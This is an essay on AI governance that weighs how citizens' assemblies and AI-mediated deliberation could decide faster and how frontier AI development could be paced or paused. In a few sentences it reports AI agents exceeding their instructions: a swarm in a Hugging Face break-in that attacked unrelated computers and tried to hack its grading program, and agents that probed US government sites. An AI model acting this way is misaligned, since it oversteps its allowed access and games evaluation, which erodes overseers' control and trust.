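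A jury is small enough to meet without widespread public interest, but politicians can easily ignore its recommendations if voters haven't noticed them. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond as models approached its thresholds. In February 2026 it reported that they had moved slowly and that growing capabilities were not naturally leading to action.

By then the risks were no longer entirely hypothetical, but waiting for public concern uses up the time that deliberating early is supposed to save. Before the subject attracts much public attention, a legislature could instead pass a law that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Sceptics who expect the condition never to be met would have less reason to oppose such a law, but also little reason to spend parliamentary time on it, so it would probably still need a few determined sponsors.

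## Making public deliberation faster

A government that missed the chance to start early can still try to shorten *D*, the time from the start of a discussion until a decision is in force. Much of the delay in Ireland's abortion reform came before and after the discussion, although online meetings and AI tools get most of the attention. The table compares Ireland's timetable with a guess at a faster one, which assumes that a permanent assembly already exists and that parliament has promised to respond by a fixed date.

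| Step | Ireland (months) | Faster version (months) | What saves the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting members and preparing evidence | 4½ | 1 | Members are already in place and know the basics |
| Discussion | 5 | 1½ | Shorter gaps between meetings; small groups online in parallel |
| Writing the report | 2 | ½ | AI drafts that members correct |
| Parliamentary committee | 6 | 2 | A deadline for the response |
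| Referendum | 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| Court challenges, legislation and start of services | 7 | 7 | Nothing |

The faster version takes 17 months instead of 29½, or 12 months in a country that needs no referendum. Shortening the discussion and the report, which AI tools could help with, saves 5 months. Setting a deadline for one parliamentary committee saves 4 months.

### Permanent assemblies and a fixed route to law

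Since 2019 the German-speaking Community of Belgium has had a permanent council of 24 randomly selected citizens. The council chooses subjects, sets up a separate assembly for each and tracks the recommendations that result. Parliament must debate them and give reasons for any it rejects.

Paris has a permanent assembly too. Its members work with the city to turn their recommendations into a legal text. Chwalisz examines this process in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a 2025 essay collection from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. In July 2024 the city council adopted the assembly's first bill, on homelessness. Drafting together saves time because lawyers don't have to start from a list of recommendations.

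A vague promise to act on a panel's proposals is worth less than a specific one. President Macron said he would pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate "without filter", but then dropped some of them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a personal essay in favour of such panels, says that more than 60 percent of the convention's 149 proposals are now in policy. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

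Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 Americans serving two-year terms. They would spend three months learning about AI before their term began, and then choose among competing "constitutions", the written principles that companies train their models to follow. Members would learn the basics once instead of starting again with each new question. But experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the companies would help teach the people who judge their work.

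A cheaper option is to use an existing assembly. For instance, Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggested paying a standing assembly on climate change to consider AI's effects on the environment.

Permanent members may become insiders over time, and lobbyists know who they are. Regular rotation limits both problems, though each rotation requires some new recruiting and teaching.

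### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertising

In 2024, scammers in Taiwan used AI-generated likenesses of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, in advertisements that cost people millions of dollars. According to the website of Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what should be done. Thousands of people volunteered, and organisers chose 447 of them by lottery to match the population.

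The 447 met in 44 online rooms of about ten people. Tang explains that the AI only facilitated, and that an idea went forward only if its author could persuade the other nine people at the table. A publicly developed language model then combined the rooms' proposals on the same day. The resulting package had three parts:

- Label unsigned advertisements as probable scams.
- Make platforms liable for losses from deepfake advertisements that users did not ask for.
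- Slow down the services of platforms that don't comply until they do.

Eighty-five percent of the members agreed with the package, and Tang reports that the other 15 percent said they could live with it. This is close to what Renn and Schweizer call a tolerated consensus.

The assembly took place on 23 March, according to a ministry official in a 2024 transcript from Tang's public archive. Parliament passed an anti-fraud law that July, less than four months later, with support from several parties. The government still had to specify which platforms the advertising rules would cover. At METR's recent doubling time, AI's time horizon would have doubled about once between the assembly and the vote.

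Tang says that impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. This figure comes from the person who ran the process, and it doesn't show how much of the drop was due to the assembly rather than the law itself. The subject was also unusually easy. Almost nobody defends scam advertisements, the harm was already visible, and members had to settle only one narrow question. The case is good evidence that several hundred people can produce usable advice in a day, but much weaker evidence that they could do so when deciding how much risk of catastrophe to accept. Tang reports that the ministry now holds such assemblies for every category of AI risk, which should eventually provide harder tests.

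### AI as a mediator

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers published experiments on a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of possible group statements.
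3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the program uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The models produce revised statements, and the participants vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), and one question took about 15 minutes. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56 percent of the time, a figure also reported in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI initially gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, then more than that after the round of criticism.

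The 56 percent preference for the AI's statements is modest, and the human mediators were people given that role for the study. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the AI wrote a statement in seconds and people took several minutes. In a group of five, this saves very little of a process that lasts months. No human mediator can combine a thousand opinions, so the gain could be larger with many participants.

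Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. An AI mediator would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. If each stage took 15 minutes, the mediation would take under an hour. Nobody has shown that this works. Tessler and colleagues also warn that a system rewarded for winning broad approval might produce short, bland statements in a large group.

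People would still need far more than an hour to understand the subject. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck, because participants have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This would be fast, but people would not hear each other's reasons or have a chance to change their minds, which is most of the point of deliberating. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy collection, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations of this kind as a substitute for real participation.

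*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection to the goal of the Habermas Machine. Volpe argues that searching for the statement most people will endorse may undermine people's freedom to work out their own positions with each other. Renn and Schweizer would share some of this worry, since they regard a clear account of why people disagree as a useful result. The same technology could probably draft such an account, but its designers would have to reward it for something other than approval.

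Later experiments have been less favourable. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people, in groups of three, divide a total of $7,200 in real donations among charities. Each group had five minutes to talk by text. An AI facilitator did not significantly increase agreement, although agreement was already so high that there was little room for improvement.

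The AI facilitator changed some of the decisions. With one version, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without AI did. Based on the transcripts, one cause may have been that the AI kept restating participants' suggestions, which gave unusual ones more weight. Participants preferred having the AI and often said that it included everyone, but it did not make their shares of the conversation more equal. In one version of the experiment, the AI wrote about 540 words per discussion, while the three people wrote 116 between them. Parisi and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, which has no obvious interest in exaggerating these problems.

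More limited help looks safer. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which a language model suggested ways to rephrase messages in political arguments. People understood each other better, and their views on policy did not shift.

Using AI can also change who takes part. In a German study of 1,850 people, participants were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* points out that the study didn't show participants how well the AI performed. Still, losing AI's critics would be a serious problem for a deliberation about AI.

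### Public deliberations on AI so far

Companies have organised several of the largest public discussions of AI. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (Landemore, August 2026) lists the main ones. In 2022, Meta ran a trial in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. In 2023 and 2024 it held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries, on questions such as how open a chatbot should be with its users and how long a company should keep their data.

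In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow, and trained a model on the answers. The resulting model was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard model. In 2025, Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week, but each person spoke only to the AI, so the users did not deliberate with one another.

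None of this gave the public a lasting say. A small internal team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution it published for its models in January 2026, with input from some outside experts and the model itself. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to develop ways of collecting public views, but Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never led to anything near the scale OpenAI could support.

Efforts outside the companies are at an earlier stage. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent global assembly that was being set up, but its first topic was to be climate change. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to include citizens in international AI governance, was still designing its community assemblies in September 2026.

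### An assembly on the pace of frontier AI

In September 2026, after the heads of several leading companies had endorsed slower AI development, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang published *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The assembly is meant to help with two linked races, one among companies and one between the American and Chinese governments, in which each side fears that its rivals will not slow down.

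Landemore and Tang compare both races to a *stag hunt*, a problem from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Anyone who leaves to chase a hare gets a small but certain meal, and the stag escapes. All the hunters would rather have the stag, so they leave only if they stop trusting the others to stay.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each of two governments, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. Racing is worth 12 if all goes well, but has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value, so it is worth 6 on average. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from slowing down too, so it should slow down if *p* is above 0.6. Assurance that raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 would change its decision from racing to slowing down, even though its goals stayed the same.

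But a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent values racing at 10.8. It would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, so no assurance could change its decision. With these numbers, the problem is a stag hunt only for governments that put the risk above about 17 percent. Landemore and Tang's proposal therefore works best among people who already agree that the danger is serious, and experts disagree about whether it is.

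Landemore and Tang think assurance requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which could provide the verification. But evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds are unlikely to reassure a rival, let alone a rival government. A global assembly could be a more credible witness because it would not belong to any of the competitors.

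The assembly's members could not check a training run themselves, but they could choose the evaluators, decide what limits to apply and announce whether companies had kept to them. Independence would be harder to achieve, because a government that punishes dissent could influence what its citizens say in the assembly, and rival governments would take that into account.

How long an assembly would take depends on how thorough it is. Landemore's August plan has three tiers:

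- **A consultation through AI models.** Companies would use products such as ChatGPT and Gemini to ask huge numbers of people what they want from AI, and could have a draft statement within months.
- **An online deliberation.** People around the world would discuss the draft with each other, with AI facilitators. This would take longer to organise.
- **Local and national assemblies.** These would feed into a final global assembly, in a process lasting several years.

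Landemore would choose the slowest process if there were time for it. Since there may not be, she wants to start with the fastest and use the slower ones to correct or replace its results.

A single online assembly could fall between these extremes. In 2021 a global assembly on climate brought 100 people together for 68 hours over 11 weeks. If preparation took four and a half months, as it did in Ireland, a similar assembly on AI could make recommendations after about seven months.

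The assembly would have no legal power over any company or country. Landemore compares the result of her August plan to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but has gained influence over decades. She adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or supplies of chips. Influence that takes decades to build would come too late if the time to act runs out in a few years, and it is unclear who would impose the penalties. Companies could promise in advance to accept the assembly's limits, but Anthropic dropped a promise to pause when the downsides of keeping it looked too great. Binding law in America and China would bring back the delays the assembly was supposed to avoid.

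Landemore and Tang can reply that players in a stag hunt don't need to be forced to cooperate. If both governments prefer a shared slowdown, a trusted public report that both are keeping to it may be enough. Enforcement matters if at least one of them would rather win than slow down together.

### How groups decide under time pressure

In a 1992 experiment, Steven Karau and Janice Kelly gave small groups too little time for a task, about the right amount, or more than they needed. Groups with too little time concentrated more on the task. Karau and Kelly proposed that time pressure narrows a group's attention to whatever seems most important for finishing. This can improve a decision if the obvious considerations are the right ones, but is likely to make it worse if the answer depends on something that only one member knows.

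Time pressure also affects how groups treat dissenters. In 1991, Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster reported a study of Israeli scouts choosing a site for a work camp. In each group, one member secretly working with the researchers argued for an unpopular site. The others judged this person more harshly for disagreeing near the deadline than for disagreeing early on.

These results don't transfer directly to a citizens' assembly, which meets for days with trained facilitators and expert witnesses. Its members often face a question with no correct answer, so nobody can score their decision as a psychologist can score an answer to a test problem. The five-minute discussions that Parisi and colleagues studied are even further from a national debate about AI. A government would need a comparison of one-weekend and five-weekend assemblies on the same question, and none of these experiments provides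 one.

The underlying tendencies probably carry over, especially to an assembly's final session, when members have to agree on a text before they go home. Organisers can guard against this by collecting objections early and in writing. They should also shorten the gaps between meetings before they cut any meetings. If Ireland's members had held their five meetings on abortion every ten days, they would have finished in about six weeks instead of five months.

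### Trust in a fast result

An opinion poll is faster than any assembly. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a poll in which 63 percent of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. But respondents didn't have to say how long the pause should last or what they would give up for it. In an August 2025 interview, Tang hoped to show that online deliberation could be faster than ordinary polling and just as rigorous, but this is still an aim.

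Fast processing can also hide disagreement. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) imagines a city that receives 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of them about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might fold those 200 into a general category or leave them out. Officials who need a report on 50,000 comments within 48 hours would have little chance to notice. Weinberg suggests showing people how the tool classified their comments, so that they can correct it, and rejecting any tool that loses minority views in independent tests. These checks would use up some of the time the tool saves.

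When the subject is AI, ownership of the tools is a further problem, because a company whose products might face restrictions would be summarising the public's views on those restrictions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) points out that the company also controls the model, the computers it runs on and the terms of use. Landemore accepts that the models are not neutral, citing an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's.

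Tang's partial remedy is to use several models, so that their disagreements leave a record that people can inspect. This would help against one model's quirks, but AI companies share some interests, such as light regulation. A publicly developed model like Taiwan's avoids more of the problem. She also calls for independent audits, ways to appeal, and purchasing rules that keep governments from depending on one supplier.

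Speed can weaken a decision's legitimacy even if the tools work perfectly. In a conversation with OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba, published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described random selection as a way to save time, but acknowledged that most people never receive an invitation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on such temporary groups. It argues that lasting publics, which go on shaping how people act together, matter more to democracy. When a company lobbies against a recommendation from 447 strangers, there is no movement or party to defend it.

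Landemore defends an imperfect start by pointing out that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But the correction often took more than a century. A hurried first draft on AI might be out of date, or impossible to change, long before anyone corrected it.

DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* argues instead that deliberation may usefully slow things down "just enough" for a decision to be legitimate and safe. This works only if a law or temporary restriction makes companies wait for the result.

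Some emergencies will move too fast for any assembly to respond. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, proposes that citizens set limits beforehand on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately. Officials could then shut down a dangerous system within hours, but would have to justify the decision to the assembly later.

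## Slowing AI development to gain time

People who can't deliberate faster may still finish in time if AI development slows down. *Pacing* means limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve, without halting progress. It lengthens the decision window, *W*, for many questions at once, whereas a temporary restriction keeps one question open.

A halt and a slowdown lengthen the window in different ways. In the first invented example, a careful decision took effect in month 36, but the window could close in month 24. A complete halt would have to last 12 months to close that gap. If progress instead runs at a fraction *f* of its former speed from month *a* onwards, the window closes in month

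a + (W − a)/f

If development slows to half speed in month 6, the remaining 18 months of progress take 36, so the window closes in month 42, six months after the decision takes effect. If the slowdown starts in month 12, the window closes in month 36, just as the decision takes effect. If it starts in month 18, the window closes in month 30 and the decision comes too late. A slowdown therefore has to start long before the discussion it protects is over.

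### The six-month pause of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the first signatories, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed. The letter proposed that developers and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly agree to pause. It said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

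No major developer stopped, no government stepped in, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. The letter had no test for "more powerful than GPT-4" and no way to check compliance. Altman complained that it lacked technical detail about what to pause. A company that stopped first would have fallen behind the others.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody in 2023 could say what they would do with the extra time from a slowdown. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

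This objection, a version of Collingridge's dilemma, is a good one against a pause for technical research but weaker against a pause for public discussion. Six months would have been enough to recruit a citizens' jury and ask it whether companies may expose people to a risk of catastrophe, and a careful answer from 2023 would probably still be useful.

### Developers ask for the means to slow down

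By 2026 many of the people building AI wanted at least the option of going slower. Employees of the leading companies published a joint statement on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The number later rose to 1,386. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society may then need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

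The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet, so someone who doubts that a slowdown will ever be necessary could sign the statement as insurance. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added a warning that pacing works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

In September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which, he says, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program grading their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that within 6 to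 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is one person's forecast, though he had commercial reasons not to make it.

His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
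2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each system safe, and that the evaluators confirm they have. Training and technical progress continue. He thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He added that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing".

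In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would cover risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because people would lose its benefits.

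### Pauses in 2026 and the time they gained

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The pause became public on 25 September, when the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A few days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

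Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although it had no incident to respond to. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

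The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The gain is so small because the rest of the company's research continues. Its staff go on running experiments and improving their methods, and when pretraining starts they can use what they have learned. Their main loss is six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made their research 6 percent faster, 42 days without it would cost them about 2.5 days of progress. (The 6 percent is invented to show the mechanism, and the project's own model has many more parts.)

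By the same reasoning, waiting before using each new model for research should gain more time than a single late start, because the wait recurs with every model and slows progress more as AI does more of the work. The table gives the project's median estimates.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
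| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3½ to 5 months |

All these estimates are very uncertain. The second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland thinks two to three days is slightly too low. The project advocates a much stricter policy, so it has some reason to find mild measures inadequate. But it treats Anthropic's 14-day wait as a worthwhile step, which makes its low estimate for the training delay easier to believe.

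In his essay, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He is measuring the loss to Anthropic, while Lifland is measuring the benefit to everyone else. A company can give up a large part of its lead and still add only a few days to the time available for decisions.

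### Three ways to enforce a slower pace

Hardly anyone has explained how a government would slow AI development without stopping it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) finds most methods almost unworkable today, but recommends preparing three of them and eventually combining them in sequence. The examples in the table come from proposals by the AI Futures Project and Amodei.

| Method | Example | What officials have to judge |
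|---|---|---|
| Input limit | A cap on the computing power a company may spend on AI research | Whether the company reports its use honestly |
| Safety gate | No training or release above a stated level of capability without better safeguards | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| Speed limit | A 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may help to build the next one | Whether the model is significantly more capable than the last |

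Safety gates are the least suitable way to pace AI development when the risk is ambiguous. People who see AI as a controllable tool and people who see it as an uncontrollable agent will disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, so they will reopen at each gate the dispute that pacing was supposed to give them time to settle. Input limits and speed limits need less agreement, because officials can count computer chips or days without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

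This is partly why the AI Futures Project prefers to cap computing power for research. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that a well-run system based on risk assessments would be ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let capabilities advance when the evidence was good. But risk assessment is subjective, which leaves more room for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse it.

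Leicht points out that companies seem able to get around input limits fairly easily. A company might describe an experiment as work for customers. Better algorithms also weaken a cap over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a company could get three times as much from the same chips, and officials would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep its effect the same.

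Economic theory offers some support for speed limits. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a technology that people learn about both by using it more and by waiting, the two kinds of learning that Gans contrasts. They prove that an adaptive cap on the technology's growth rate gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the details of the learning. It is also the only rule with this property that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result suits a technology whose scale officials can measure, but AI has no agreed measure of scale, and a benchmark can stop being a reliable measure just as the limit starts to matter.

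Leicht also gives people who dislike regulation a reason to support slowing AI. If AI moves slowly enough for security teams and ordinary institutions to keep up, governments may need fewer drastic rules. If it moves too fast, frightened politicians may shut down a laboratory or ban new models. He expects Congress or the White House to want a slowdown eventually, and worries that they will choose a crude one if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

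### The rival who might not slow down

President Trump rejected the proposal within days of Amodei's September essay. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. He also said that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*).

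Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that some of Trump's allies saw the warnings as a ploy by the largest companies to obtain rules that favour them. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, said that companies worried about the pace could slow themselves down without forcing their competitors to do the same. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said he would recall members to vote "if we had the solution", but warned against passing rules that Congress did not yet understand.

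Johnson's worry is reasonable, and much the same as the one Amodei had about laws in 2023. Sacks' suggestion is less persuasive now that Anthropic has tried it. A company can slow itself down, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay gained two or three days.

The administration has accepted some cooperation on AI safety and some checks on how companies build AI, but no limit on how fast they build it. In September, Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, although he said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes". The White House also drew up a voluntary accord with AI companies, which according to Amodei recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

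Whether rivalry with China rules out a slowdown depends on what each side wants and believes. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disputes the common assumption that each side will race whatever the other does. In his example, a country that builds superintelligence alone runs a 50 percent risk of human extinction. If its rival builds it first, the risk is 60 percent, and if neither rushes, it is 10 percent. A country should then rush if its rival does, but if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent. The example has the same structure as the stag hunt that Landemore and Tang describe.

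His example leaves out how much each side wants to win. Suppose a government assigns a value of 10 to a future that it leads, 7 to one that it shares, and 0 to extinction. Rushing alone is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5. Mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, so the government prefers restraint. It would rush only if leading were worth more than 12.6, nearly twice as much as sharing. As in the stag hunt, this gives no reason for restraint to a government that sees little danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a player may not even want an agreement in which everyone slows down, and Trump's remark about winning is consistent with that position.

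Carlsmith also distinguishes between restraint by one player and restraint by several. A leader can "burn a lead" by using its head start to work on safety without falling behind, but only for as long as the lead lasts. Amodei puts America's lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months. That is long enough for a citizens' jury but too short for Ireland's 25-month process or for most federal laws.

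Because America's lead over China is so short, the AI Futures Project wants a full pause. Its members think making superintelligence safe will take many years, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing the race.

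This follows from their premises, and the fallback addresses the charge that they would let China win. But China might continue its research during the talks, in which case America would use up its lead while negotiating. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that this wouldn't depend much on an international agreement. The underlying disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe, which a few weeks of talks won't resolve.

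An agreement would bring problems of its own. Carlsmith notes that inspectors can track chips more easily than algorithms, and better algorithms would steadily make any hidden chips more powerful. A regime that only stops progress is also simpler than one that allows safety research and approves further steps. To approve a step, an international body might have to see companies' secret methods, and it could gain great power over the technology. On balance he still favours "building the brakes", so that people can slow AI down if the evidence shows they must.

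### Who may act first

Agreeing to slow AI development is itself a decision about an ambiguous risk. The remedy is circular if people must deliberate broadly before slowing AI down but can't finish deliberating unless they slow it down first. In the invented example, a parliament and regulator that started immediately would need 22 months to impose a slowdown. If progress then fell to half speed, the window would close in month 26 instead of month 24, still ten months before the careful decision was ready.

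Some steps need far less agreement than others, so they can come first. A company already has authority over its own training runs, so it can delay one without anyone having to settle the probability of extinction. It can do so immediately and reverse the decision a month later, and the people who lose most directly are its owners, its staff and the customers who wanted the model.

Several companies acting together need more authority than one acting alone. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever its purpose, and in September Amodei asked the US government for a waiver from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. There is good reason to make companies ask for permission, because their agreement would affect patients waiting for a treatment and smaller companies trying to catch up, and neither group would have a say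 in it.

A president can bring companies together quickly, as the White House did with its accord, but a company that leaves a voluntary accord is no longer bound by it. A legislature has the best claim to limit everyone's pace, but it is the slowest to act. Basu thought agreement on federal regulation was almost unimaginable in 2026, and probably until early 2029, whichever party controlled Congress. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, also thought significant safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident.

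One way out of this circle is to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to impose one, as the July statement proposes. Officials could learn how to verify computing use and write a legal procedure for a slowdown while debate continued over whether one was needed. Legislators could then authorise a short slowdown that ends unless they vote to renew it. A 90-day slowdown imposes less on its opponents than a ten-year one, so it requires less agreement. Opponents may still object that a government with the power to slow development will find reasons to use it. They have a point, and publishing the conditions for a slowdown and allowing appeals would only partly address their concern.

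A company that helps design a slowdown has a stake in the result. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but sees Anthropic as a company that is winning the race and proposing rules that benefit it, which it can revise when they get in its way. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went public in November and raised $81 billion, in what Ortutay describes as the largest initial public offering on record.

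Karpf argues more specifically that embedded evaluators lack government backing and independence. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. If an AI company or its investors pay evaluators as much as the company's engineers, the evaluators depend on the people they are checking. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

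Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He wants the law to require evaluators and outside testing. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that a federal law should be a floor that states can build on, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness. A company that wanted only convenient rules would be unlikely to ask for stricter state laws and lawsuits. But until Congress acts, Anthropic can still end its voluntary measures, as it did in February when it dropped its promise to pause. Karpf's objection to a company setting the pace for society therefore stands, though it is no reason for the company to go faster in the meantime.

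### What public support authorises

American polls from 2026 show considerable support for slowing AI development. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, titled its October poll results *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In the poll that Austin cites, 63 percent favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place.

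A person can think AI is developing "too fast" without wanting the government to intervene. Some people may mean that AI threatens their jobs, and others that it threatens humanity. A waiting period for AI research might satisfy people worried about humanity without helping those worried about their jobs.

The 63 percent figure measures support for an actual policy, but the question combines two policies. Someone who isn't worried about AI but blames data centres for a higher electricity bill could easily say yes. The wording also includes the safeguards but leaves out the drawbacks. If, say, a third of those supporters changed their minds on learning that Chinese developers planned to carry on, support would fall to 42 percent.

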